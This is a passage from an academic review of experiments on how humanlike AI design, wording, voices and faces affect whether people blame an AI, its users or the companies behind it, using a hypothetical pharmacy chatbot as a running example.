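People may have blamed BeBetter and Alex to different degrees, even though the difference was not significant. Each version had only about 50 readers, and Qiao and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, so only a large gap would have counted as significant. Alex is also a named founder, and people might judge a company differently when no individual represents it.

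Qiao and colleagues varied one humanlike quality, empathy. The therapist either calmed the patient and guided her through breathing exercises, followed a script, or was uncaring. Participants blamed everyone least when the therapist was most caring, but calming a distressed patient is also better treatment, so the study cannot show whether the humanlike manner or the better care reduced blame. It also did not test the effect of a name, a face or a voice.

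In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick studied a different change, in which a machine replaces the person who would have caused the harm. They compared harms caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms caused by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. People blamed drivers more than they blamed users of autonomous vehicles, and blamed soldiers who caused harm themselves more than soldiers who had handed their duties to a robot.

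As the driver or soldier became less involved, or knew less about the programming that led to the harm, people shifted blame from the user to the manufacturers and the technology company's executives. Critics of humanlike design fear the opposite, that blame will shift away from companies.

The result was the same whether participants rated degrees of blame or divided a total among the parties, so it is more robust than the fall in the company's share in Joo's Study 3, which appeared only on a fixed-sum scale. McManus and colleagues varied how much the human was involved, not how humanlike the machine seemed. Applied to Clara, their finding suggests that people would put less blame on a customer who knew nothing about how the system worked and more on the companies. But the customer decided to take the tablets, so she was more involved than a passenger in a self-driving car.

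### How much blame the user loses

Autonomous vehicles take over the driving, but many AI systems only advise a person who then acts. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested whether advice alone reduces the person's responsibility. In their main study, 746 participants read about a driver at a junction with poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The car's AI assistant is either on or off, and the driver either crashes or avoids a crash. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from -100 to 100.

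When the driver crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was off, and they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. The driver still kept most of the blame, with a rating 68 points above the active assistant's. The assistant's rating rose much more, by 137 points, when the driver avoided a crash, and participants held it about as responsible for the good outcome as they held the driver.

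This study did vary a humanlike cue by having the assistant either give spoken instructions or make the steering wheel vibrate. The difference had no detectable effect on responsibility, and the vibration reduced the driver's responsibility about as much as the voice did. However, participants only read about the voice, and hearing one might have a stronger effect. They also described both kinds of assistant as tools, so they did not need to think of the assistant as a person to hold it partly responsible.

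Longin and colleagues argue that AI is what reduces the driver's responsibility, because in a follow-up study with 194 people a warning system without AI did not reduce it significantly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the driver's rating still fell by 17 points, and the reported confidence interval, from 5.6 to 28.7 points, excludes zero even though the main statistical test was not significant. The fall was 11 points smaller than with the AI assistant, but the margin of error on that difference, calculated from the two published intervals, is about 15 points. People might hold a driver slightly less responsible when any warning system is working, whether or not it contains AI.

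Carro and Lagnado's results also fit the idea that the user's blame changes more easily than the developer's, since only the user's changed significantly when the AI had more agency.

#### Users who judge themselves

The participants in those experiments judged someone else. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, asked people about their own responsibility after working with a robot. They had 292 students spend about 20 minutes collecting parts with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was and carried the bins. Chip was a man, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot, and the instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. A hidden operator controlled the robot and spoke for it.

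The two robots were the same machine with different coverings. The humanlike version had a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, and the machinelike version was a silver box. In a pilot study with 94 people, the humanlike version scored 3.69 and the machinelike version 2.90 on a 7-point scale of human likeness, so even the humanlike robot did not seem very human.

Hinds and colleagues built small problems into the task, such as too few parts of the right colour or directions to the wrong drawer. Every pair then received the same fairly good scores. Students who had worked with the humanlike robot felt less responsible for the task than those with the machinelike one (a correlation of -0.18) and gave the robot more credit (0.20), but they did not blame it more for mistakes. The correlation for blame was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly -0.11 to 0.17, based on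 about 195 students in the robot conditions.

This is direct evidence that a humanlike appearance can reduce a user's sense of responsibility, which could make the user careless. It comes from students working with a physical robot rather than reading a story. But feeling less responsible for a job is different from deciding that the robot was at fault, so the study does not show that a humanlike appearance makes people blame a robot. The mistakes were also trivial, and the students might have looked harder for someone to blame if the task had gone badly wrong.

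Users have more reason to blame the machine when the alternative is to blame themselves. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, studied this motive in three studies with 1,259 people. In the first (391 people), participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode and that the car had hit a pedestrian. On a scale from -50 to 50, they rated themselves -32.6 on average and Alex -36.0.

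Participants also rated the car as having more agency when it was their own (3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.5). Dong and Bocian treat perceived agency as a stand-in for the AI's responsibility and argue that people see more of it when they need an excuse. If so, some anthropomorphism results from wanting to avoid blame rather than causing people to blame the AI. But the published agency ratings do not separate the accident story from a second story in which the car avoided an accident, so people may see more agency in their own car even when they have nothing to excuse.

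The second study (587 people) gives clearer evidence of self-serving judgment. Some participants imagined that they, or someone called Riley, had kept $8 of $10 and given $2 to a stranger. Before the choice, an AI adviser called Delphi had described this split as either ethical or unethical. The table gives the average moral judgment of the person who kept the $8, again on a scale from -50 to 50.

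| Delphi's advice | Participant | Riley |
|---|---|---|
| The split is ethical | -11.6 | -20.8 |
| The split is unethical | -18.2 | -12.9 |

Participants treated Delphi's approval as an excuse for themselves but not for Riley, whom they judged more harshly for doing what the AI had approved. When Delphi disapproved, they were harder on themselves than on Riley. Involving an AI therefore did not always protect the user, and advice against a choice left people with less excuse for making it. Dong and Bocian infer that participants shifted responsibility to Delphi, but they did not ask participants how responsible Delphi was.

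In the third study, 281 people judged a man or a woman who made the same selfish choice. When Delphi had approved the choice, participants were more lenient towards someone of their own gender (-0.5, compared with -7.6 for the other gender). Without Delphi, the ratings differed little (-9.9 and -8.6). The published text seems to have swapped the significance tests for these two comparisons, since it reports the smaller gap as the significant one. The averages, and the test of whether the gap depended on Delphi, support the conclusion that people use an AI to excuse those they favour.

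None of the three studies varied how humanlike the AI appeared, so Dong and Bocian did not test whether a more humanlike adviser makes a better excuse. It might, if users find it easier to say "Clara told me it was fine" than "the software returned a positive result".

### What a defender of transfer can answer

Someone who believes that humanlike design takes blame off companies can reply that these experiments never put the two things together.

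| Study | Humanlike presentation | Parties judged besides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba | Same name in every version; perceived mind measured | Deployer, development team |
| Lima and colleagues | Absent | Developer, deployer |
| Qiao and colleagues | Empathy varied, together with quality of care | Founder, clinician |
| McManus and colleagues | Not the factor under test | User, manufacturer, executives |
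| Longin and colleagues | Voice or vibration | Driver |
| Hinds and colleagues | Robot's appearance varied | The participant |
| Dong and Bocian | Not varied; perceived agency measured in one study | Person using the AI |

Longin and colleagues varied a humanlike cue, as did Hinds and colleagues, but neither group asked about a company. The researchers who did ask about companies varied something other than a humanlike cue. The experiments show that people can blame a machine without excusing its makers, but they did not test whether a warm voice or a friendly name changes how much people blame the makers.

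This reply is weaker if humanlike design is supposed to protect companies by making an AI seem to act on its own intentions. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba gave their robot an explicit intention to harm, and the company's blame either stayed about the same or rose. A name or a voice is a much weaker sign of intention, so a defender of the view needs a different explanation of how humanlike design would help the company.

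People may overlook the company when nobody asks them about it. Lima and colleagues found a little support for this in participants' explanations of their ratings of the AI. Between 56 and 63 percent of participants mentioned neither the developer nor the deployer. In the second study, these participants blamed both organisations slightly less than others did. In the third they blamed only the hospital less, and in the first there was no difference. However, the question was about the AI, so participants who didn't mention the organisations had not necessarily overlooked them.

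A defender can also cite participants' comments about programming. People who pointed out that humans had programmed the AI, or that it could only follow its programming, blamed the AI 1.02 points less and the developer 0.51 points more. If a lifelike personality makes people think less about the programming, they might not place that extra blame on the developer. This is a plausible way for blame to transfer from the developer to the AI. An experiment could test it by giving the same system a plain or a humanlike manner and asking people to explain who was at fault before naming any company.

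Blame could also move from the company to its own engineers. Participants in all three of Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's experiments blamed the development team more than the company when the robot acted on purpose. Joo's Study 3 found weak signs that blame shifted towards the programmer. A business might suffer less if the public blames a few careless engineers rather than the executives who set the budget and the deadline. But McManus and colleagues found that people shifted blame to executives as the human user became less involved.

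The defender's best remaining argument may be that these machines were not very humanlike. George was a factory robot, and Longin and colleagues' assistant only gave driving warnings. Even BeBetter, the closest to a modern chatbot, was a character in a short story. People who talk to the same chatbot every evening for months may come to see it as separate from the company that runs it, but none of these experiments tested that kind of relationship.

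## The view that humanlike design softens blame or changes the standard of judgment

Humanlike design could also make people more lenient. Mello and colleagues found that people trust a more humanlike chatbot more, and someone who trusts a machine may doubt that an accident was its fault. People could then blame both the AI and the company less. They might instead judge the machine by the standards they apply to other people, which could reduce or increase blame depending on what the machine did.

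### An accident in a driving simulator

The best-known evidence for softening comes from Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*. They put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly gave each one of three cars:

- a normal car that the participant drove;
- an autonomous car that could control its own steering and speed;
- the same autonomous car with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice.

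The recordings closely followed a script that an experimenter read to people in the plain autonomous car, so the two groups heard much the same information.

After a first drive of about six minutes, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Iris scored higher than the plain autonomous car (d = 0.65, measured in standard deviations). During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out quickly and hit every participant's car except one, a normal car. Judging by their heart rates and how startled they looked on video, people in Iris stayed calmer than people in the plain autonomous car (d = 0.68), although the two groups' self-reported trust in the car did not differ significantly.

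Participants blamed Iris, the autonomous car with humanlike features, less than the plain autonomous car (d = 0.44, p = .03). Because the p-value is close to .05, the true effect could be near zero or about twice this estimate. Participants blamed both autonomous cars more than the normal car (d = 1.29 for the plain version and 0.85 for Iris), so the humanlike features removed only part of the extra blame from autonomy.

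Waytz and colleagues had predicted this result because the other driver caused the crash. When two parties could be responsible for a failure, they argue, people tend to blame the one that seems less competent. Iris seemed competent, so it looked like a careful driver hit by someone else. They did not test a crash caused by the participant's side, because they could not create a uniform accident that was clearly that side's fault. On the path model, the result could reverse in such a crash, because a driver with more capacity to prevent an accident deserves more blame for causing one.

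Clara's bad advice about the cold remedy was Clara's own error, so it differs from the kind of accident tested in the simulator. A closer match would be a story in which the customer's clinic sent the pharmacy the wrong list of her medicines and Clara relied on it.

Trust is also only a likely explanation. The published analysis links perceived mind to trust but does not test whether trust accounts for the lower blame. A familiar voice may instead have kept people calm, and calm people may blame less.

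#### Who benefited from the lower blame

The experiment cannot show whether the company benefited, because Waytz and colleagues averaged six ratings into one score. Participants rated how responsible the car, its designers and its company were. They also rated how strongly they felt that, if the same accident happened in the real world, the car should be destroyed and its engineer and company punished.

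An average blame score can fall even when blame for one party rises. Suppose people in the plain car had rated the car's blame at 6, the designers' at 3 and the company's at 3, for an average of 4. If people in Iris had rated the car's blame at 2, the designers' at 3 and the company's at 4, the average would have dropped to 3 even though the company's blame rose. These numbers are invented, but readers can't tell from the published average whether the company's blame rose or fell.

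The score's reliability of .90 for six items implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between them, so people who blamed the car more also tended to blame its makers more. Mello and colleagues found the opposite relationship between blame for the AI and blame for the company. This evidence is limited because some of the 0.6 probably comes from the normal car, whose drivers had little reason to blame the car or its makers, and because the correlation cannot show how the humanlike features affected blame for each party.

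### Judging a machine by human standards

Seeing a machine as a person could change the standard people judge it by, as well as make them more lenient. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) studied a dilemma in which a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Earlier work had found that people blame a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blame a robot more for doing nothing.

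The new experiments tested whether the robot's appearance matters. Some participants read identical text about a "repair robot" next to a drawing of either a mechanical or a humanoid robot. Others read about a human repairman or an AI with no robot body. Participants then rated how much blame the repairer deserved on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible". The third experiment replaced the side track with a heavy cart that would slow the train, and some of its participants saw no drawing.

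The table gives the average blame for intervening minus the average blame for doing nothing. A negative number means that people blamed inaction more.

| Experiment | Total participants | Human | Mechanical robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral wording) | 633 | +20.1 | -7.4 | +10.3 |
| 2 | 941 | +18.1 | +13.4 | Positive |
| 3 (with drawings) | 423 | +17.7 | -5.1 | Similar to human |

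In the first and third experiments, people judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, but judged the mechanical robot differently. The second experiment, the largest, did not replicate this, and the statistical evidence from the other two is weak. When Malle and Scheutz compared the two robots directly in the first experiment, the difference was not significant (p = .11). In the third, the difference between the mechanical robot and the human had a p-value of .08.

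The results for the AI further complicate the explanation, because it looked the least human of the four, yet people's blame for it followed the same pattern as their blame for a human. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have no clear picture of an "AI" and fall back on a general sense of right and wrong. If so, people can apply human standards to a machine without thinking of it as humanlike.

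Even if the effect of appearance is real, it doesn't always soften blame, because a robot judged as a human gets more blame for sacrificing one person and less for standing by. In each experiment, between 23 and 36 percent of participants rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent at all. The researchers asked only how much blame the repairer deserved, so the results don't show how much people blame the company that built the robot.

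#### Why human standards could excuse an accident

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, offer a more precise account of how the two standards differ. In their experiment, 625 people judged nine stories about Alice, who might swerve to avoid a falling tree and injure a pedestrian, or give lower pay rises to women. Some read that Alice was human. Others read that Alice was a machine with more or less agency and more or less capacity to feel. They rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each action was, and the researchers estimated how the first two ratings predicted the third:

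wrongness (human) = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention

wrongness (machine) = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

People give more weight to harm and less to intention when they judge a machine's action than when they judge a human's. On scales from 0 to 1, the equations predict that an action causing maximum harm (1) with no intention (0) will get a wrongness rating of 0.37 if a human did it and 0.53 if a machine did. If the same harm is fully intentional, the predictions are 0.96 for a human and 0.91 for a machine. These are extreme cases rather than observed averages, but they illustrate why the standard applied to humans is more lenient on accidents and slightly stricter on deliberate harm.

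People judged the machine more like a human when it was described as having more agency, but not when it was described as having more feeling. If Clara seemed able to plan and decide, people might therefore see an honest mistake as less wrong, even if they did not trust Clara more. However, the study measured how wrong people thought an action was, rather than blame.

People may also judge machines and humans the same way without any humanlike design. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and that this difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. That fits the simulator result, where another driver's obvious mistake gave people a reason to excuse the car.

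People can judge a very lifelike machine more harshly if it looks unsettling. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) showed 624 people photographs of a human or one of four robots and asked how moral its decisions were in dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others. People approved less of the sacrifice when a creepy robot chose it than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot did. One of the two creepy robots was extremely lifelike and the other very mechanical, so creepiness seemed to matter more than human likeness. These results also conflict with Malle and Scheutz, although Laakasuo's dilemmas were more personal and participants judged the decision's morality rather than the robot's blame.

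### Angry customers and disappointed expectations

Research on customer service has found that humanlike design can make angry customers harsher on the company. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) began with 461,689 conversations between customers of a telecommunications company and its chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a page about its likes and dislikes. The researchers treated a customer's use of the chatbot's name as a sign of seeing it as human. Among customers who used angry language, those who used the name more often were less satisfied. Every customer met the same chatbot, so this analysis could not show the effect of its design.

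Four experiments then varied the chatbot's design. Participants imagined having a problem with a camera order or trouble finding information about a camera, and contacted either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and used the word "I". The angry versions of the story added delays, time on hold and transfers between employees. The table gives the averages for angry participants whose problem was not resolved and who were not warned about the chatbot's limits.

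| Measure | Plain chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company (1 to 7), first test | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Opinion of the company (1 to 7), second test | 4.63 | 3.90 |

When the story did not make participants angry, Jamie had no significant effect on their satisfaction or intention to buy. In a supplementary experiment, sad participants were more satisfied with the humanlike chatbot (2.53 versus 1.90), so a bad mood alone does not explain the harsher reaction.

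Crolic and colleagues attribute the pattern to expectations. Before the conversation, people expected more of Jamie than of the plain system (5.50 versus 4.94 out of 7). Afterwards they rated the two about equally (3.88 and 4.09), so Jamie had disappointed them more. On this account, angry people are more willing to punish a company for the disappointment.

Two of the experiments tested this account. When the chatbot solved the problem, its design no longer made a significant difference to angry participants' opinion of the company. The difference also disappeared when the chatbot warned them not to expect too much (4.25 for the plain version and 4.32 for Jamie). The idea that expectations matter more to angry customers than to calm ones has less support, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

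Despite the paper's title, the experiments did not ask who was at fault. A customer can think less of a company for using an irritating chatbot without blaming the company for a broken camera. But Jamie did not shield the company from criticism, since angry customers thought less of the company and were less willing to buy from it.

### Whom customers blame when a chatbot fails

Later researchers did ask about responsibility, and some findings favour companies with humanlike chatbots. Pavone and Meyer-Waarden (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, report three experiments in which customers blamed the company more after a chatbot failed them than after a human employee did. Customers thought the chatbot had no intentions and no control over them, so they did not hold it responsible. The researchers suggest that humanlike visual cues might reduce the blame on the company.

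*May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?* reports two experiments with a human, a humanoid robot and a robot that did not look human. The less humanlike the agent was, the more people held the firm responsible for the failure. Those who blamed the firm were also less forgiving. This is some of the most direct evidence that humanlike presentation can protect a company. In Joo's Study 2, by contrast, blame for the company did not fall. But a human employee can be at fault in ways that a robot cannot, so the relevant comparison for design is between the two robots. The finding would fit transfer if blame for the robot rose, or softening if it fell.

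Customers may also never ask who was responsible. In two experiments reported in *Artificial Normality* (2026), Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues found that minor errors seemed more normal when a chatbot seemed more human, because people expect humans to make mistakes. Users then searched less for a cause and stayed more satisfied. A company could benefit from this without anyone judging it innocent. Experiments that ask every participant to rate the company would tend to miss this effect.

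The same leniency seems to extend to false statements. Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, found that a chatbot's hallucinations, or made-up information, reduced customers' satisfaction less when customers perceived the chatbot as more humanlike. However, customers may be much less tolerant of an invented drug interaction than of a minor error such as an invented opening time.

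Some of this leniency may come from warmth rather than apparent competence. Yam and colleagues (2021) studied guests at a hotel staffed by robots, then repeated the work in a laboratory. Failures reduced satisfaction less among people who thought the robots could feel, but seeing more agency in the robots had no such effect. Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024), in *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, similarly found that perceived humanness affected users' feelings, which in turn affected their satisfaction with error-prone chatbots. The explanation for the driving simulator results relies on competence, so the two kinds of leniency may have different causes.

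#### Findings that conflict

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, found the reverse of the pattern among angry customers. In their first experiment, 286 business students imagined that a restaurant's agent had failed to book them a table. On a scale from 1 to 7, their wish to avoid the restaurant averaged 5.31 after a human agent failed, 5.62 after a humanlike chatbot and 5.95 after a plain one. The difference between the two chatbots was significant when the table was for an anniversary (5.61 and 6.02) but not when the occasion was ordinary.

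The expectations account might seem to predict that people with a ruined anniversary, who are presumably upset, would punish the humanlike chatbot more. Timing may explain the difference. Crolic and colleagues made people angry before having them talk with the chatbot. The students looked at a conversation in which the booking had already failed, so they had little time to build up hopes. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, and the studies also differed in participants, stories and measures.

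The type of failure may matter too. Huang and Lo (2025) found that customers were less forgiving and more dissatisfied with a more humanlike service agent when the fault lay in how the agent delivered the service, but not when the outcome itself was the problem. Customers might expect a humanlike agent to have better manners, but not to have more rooms available.

Two recent meta-analyses do not resolve whether humanlike design changes blame, because they compare automated agents with human ones. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 effects from 327 studies, and *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) analysed 1,191 effects. Testing whether giving a chatbot a human name, such as Jamie, moves blame away from its company requires comparing two versions of the same chatbot.

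### When each pattern should appear

Humanlike design can raise trust, raise expectations and make a machine seem more capable of preventing harm. The findings are easier to reconcile if these effects can occur together and the circumstances of the failure determine which matters most. The table shows what the evidence and theories would predict. The predictions in the second and third rows are the least certain.

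| Situation | Likely effect of humanlike design |
|---|---|
| Someone else plainly caused the harm | Less blame for the AI and its makers combined |
| The AI plainly caused the harm and could have prevented it | More blame for the AI; the company's blame may stay the same or rise |
| The cause is unclear | Less blame if the AI seems too competent to have made the mistake |
| The error is small and the user is calm | Less interest in finding a cause, and milder reactions |
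| The user arrives angry and the AI fails to help | A worse opinion of the company |
| The AI meets the expectations it raised | Little difference from a plain design |

An experiment could test the first two rows with two versions of Clara's story. In one version, the clinic's records are wrong, and in the other, Clara misreads correct records. Half the participants for each version would hear the warm voice and the name, and half would use a plain text service. They would then rate Clara, the developer and the pharmacy chain separately. If apparent competence is what softens blame, the warm voice should reduce blame when the clinic is at fault, but have no effect or increase blame when Clara is.

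Humanlike design seems least likely to soften blame when the harm is serious. A customer who has spent three nights in hospital has good reason to be angry and to look for a cause, and Clara's reply is the obvious place to start. Most of the evidence for leniency involves missed bookings, minor chatbot errors and a simulated crash that someone else caused, so a company has more reason to expect patience with small mistakes than protection after a serious injury.

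## Which features matter: voice, face, name, wording or autonomy

Clara's first name, warm voice and use of "I" are humanlike presentation. Clara also has autonomy, the capacity to act for some time without a person directing it, because it answers questions about medicines without a pharmacist checking the replies. A system can have either feature without the other. For example, a pharmacist could approve every answer before Clara reads it aloud, and a nameless text service could advise customers on its own.

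Few experiments vary an AI's presentation separately from its autonomy. A company could influence whom people blame by giving its product a new voice if presentation affects blame, but the voice would matter little if blame depends on how independent people believe the system to be. Joo's humanlike description of an AI, for example, combined a name and hobbies with a claim that the AI could make intentional decisions. Waytz and colleagues kept their car's autonomy constant, but added a name, a gender and a voice together.

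Many researchers also measure only perceived mind or trust. A cue can make a chatbot seem more human without changing how much people blame it, so these studies don't show whether a cue affects blame.

### Voice, first-person speech and conversation

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the effects of speech and wording with 1,530 American adults and a simulated language model. The system answered in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself "I" or "The system". Adding speech made people anthropomorphize the system more and think its answers more accurate. Saying "I" had no general effect.

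Adults aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphized and trusted the system less than older generations did, but the cues had much the same effect at every age. Those aged 58 to 78 were more likely to check its information about medication elsewhere. An older customer might therefore be more likely to check Clara's advice, with or without the warm voice.

Cohn and colleagues did not measure blame. Longin and colleagues measured responsibility and found no difference between a spoken warning and a vibrating steering wheel, but their participants only read about the voice.

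Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had people chat with a real chatbot, in text and in their own languages. Their main experiment had 2,400 participants in six countries and varied two sets of cues:

- **Design:** a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length.
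- **Sociability:** warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and a personality that adapted to the user.

Each set alone raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot seemed by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, and the two together raised them by 0.39. But the most humanlike version did not seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. People sent it more messages, but in a game that tested trust, they gave it about as many points as they gave the least humanlike version. This conflicts with Mello and colleagues' finding that more humanlike language increased trust on every measure.

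These results suggest why a friendly manner might not affect blame. On the path model, people blame an agent only if they think it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour, so a chatbot that seems more human but no more intelligent or conscious would give them little new reason to blame it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not test this. The conversations were about everyday topics such as food, and nobody came to harm. All four researchers did the work at Google, which makes chatbots.

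In their first experiment, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75 percent of participants called the chatbot conscious when asked to rate it, but fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness when asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not. They more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). Rating scales for perceived mind may therefore record beliefs that people would not have considered unprompted, and that might play little part when they blame someone.

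A sociable manner may help a company in other ways. Kuanr and colleagues found that after a humanlike chatbot failed, customers avoided the brand less if the chatbot had used a sociable style rather than a task-focused one. This finding doesn't show whom customers blamed for the failure.

### Faces and bodies

People blame a humanoid robot that wrongs them in person. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, had 40 students each spend 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie, which a hidden researcher controlled. Each student could win $20 by finding seven objects in a room within two minutes. All of them found at least seven, but Robovie said they had found only five. Most students argued, and some accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington.

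In interviews afterwards, 65 percent of the 40 students held Robovie accountable to some degree, though with so few students the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent. They held Robovie less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. Robovie differs from a vending machine in having a body and a voice, making conversation and seeming to judge for itself, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered.

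Kawai and colleagues compared partners with different bodies in a game for money. Each of 48 Japanese participants played ten rounds against a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each round, both players chose to take more or to give way, and if both made the same choice, neither gained. The researchers told participants that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average, but they had invented this figure, and no participant reached it. The partners' choices were in random order, so their behaviour gave no reason to blame one partner more than another.

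Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how responsible the partner was for their poor result. The averages were 3.42 for the woman, 3.02 for the robot and 3.10 for the computer, and did not differ significantly. After the game, they attributed more agency to the robot than to the computer, but did not hold it more responsible.

For the robot, the correlations fit both of Kawai and colleagues' predictions. Responsibility rose with perceived feeling (0.34) and fell with perceived agency (-0.43). Responsibility was measured as the participant's rating of the partner's responsibility minus their rating of their own, so people who thought the robot capable tended to take more of the responsibility for losing. The correlations for the computer were weaker and not significant, but in the same directions (0.28 and -0.23), so the robot's body may have mattered less than the contrast in significance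 suggests.

An experiment by Hinds and colleagues found almost no link between a robot's appearance and blame, although Kawai and colleagues cite it as evidence that people blame a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one.

*Who Is to Blame*, a study of on-screen characters, found that a partner's appearance changed how participants assigned responsibility and how many of them said a mistake was their own. Participants played a sound-guessing game with a partner that had no visible form or looked like a human, a robot, a dog or an angel. The researchers made sure that every pair failed and that nobody could tell who had made the mistake. Responsibility was correlated with how much the partner seemed able to feel. But a dog and an angel differ from a human in many ways besides human likeness.

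None of these experiments measured how much people blamed a company. The best reasons to think that a face or body can protect a company from blame are still the service-robot experiments in *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?* and Pavone and Meyer-Waarden's suggestion about chatbots' visual cues.

A humanlike robot may protect a firm from some of the blame without reducing its responsibility for fixing the problem. In the experiments on service robots, people held the firm more responsible for the remedy, and the agent less, when the agent was a robot than when it was a human. A hotel with a humanoid receptionist might get less blame for losing a booking, but guests would still expect the hotel to find them a room.

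### Displays of emotion and apologies

A robot can express guilt about what it has done. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, had a small humanoid robot describe a runaway train with four miners on board. Flipping a switch would have saved them and killed one other miner. The robot had not flipped it, so the four died. In one version it reported this flatly, and in the other it also said it felt guilty and ashamed, looked down, and showed blue light in its eyes. Groups of 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot on video, and a third group of 106 met it in a Dutch laboratory.

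Participants in all three experiments saw more of a mind in the emotional version. Among the Americans, its perceived capacity to feel rose from 2.72 to 4.06 on a 7-point scale, and its perceived agency rose from 3.95 to 5.08, although the robot had shown no extra ability to plan or think. Gray and colleagues found that perceived agency is associated with deserving punishment, and perceived feeling with deserving protection. If showing emotion raises both perceptions, designers cannot count on it to win only sympathy.

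In the two video experiments, people put little blame on the robot for the four deaths, averaging 3.13 and 2.59 out of 7. Perceived mind did not significantly predict blame in the main analysis of any experiment. In an exploratory analysis of the American data, people who saw more feeling in the robot blamed it slightly more (p = .049). In the same data, people who would have flipped the switch themselves blamed the robot more than those who would not (3.01 versus 2.18). This difference fits the path model, in which blame begins with a broken norm, but the later experiments did not clearly replicate it.

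The experiments cannot show whether admitting a decision reduces blame, because the robot did so in both versions. The main analyses tested whether perceived mind predicted blame, not whether the emotional robot received less blame than the unemotional one.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies for three chatbot mistakes. The apologies either just said "I'm sorry", explained the cause of the error, or sympathetically acknowledged its effect on the user. People generally preferred explanations, but they preferred the sympathetic apology when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman interested in engineering, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation.

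Ashktorab and colleagues did not measure blame, and people may prefer an apology without blaming someone less after hearing it. The apologies could still affect whom people blame. The explanatory apology for the career advice attributed the error to stereotypes in the training data, which a listener might connect to the company that trained the system. The sympathetic apology described the harm but gave no cause that a listener could connect to the company.

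Ashktorab and colleagues also describe research by Kim and Song on regaining trust after an error. Humanlike agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves, while machinelike agents regained more when they blamed something external. A company that followed this finding would have Clara take the blame, whatever the company had done wrong.

People may not accept such a confession. Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their own actions at an average of only 2.53 out of 7. When they explained their ratings, 39 percent described chatbots as programmed code, and 31 percent pointed to humans, including users and developers.

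### Wording

Journalists and companies choose how to describe a system after it fails. Like Freire and colleagues, Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" something obscures the company's role. Research on accidents caused by people gives this argument some support. Fausey and Boroditsky found that people blamed a woman more, and held her liable for more money, when they read that she had "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled".

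In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested agentive wording, which makes the AI the grammatical doer. They gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from a company called Health A.I. In the agentive version, the model "made an error when it recommended" an unsafe cold remedy. In the other version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." In the story, several people went to hospital and one died.

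The second version also gave the company a larger role, describing it as creating the model and supplying the data. Both versions ended with families preparing to sue Health A.I., so every reader was reminded of the company.

Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients, on a scale that went up to 100. These were the averages:

| Party | Agentive wording | Other wording |
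|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.07 | 69.29 |
| AI | 49.89 | 49.14 |
| Patients | 42.82 | 42.09 |

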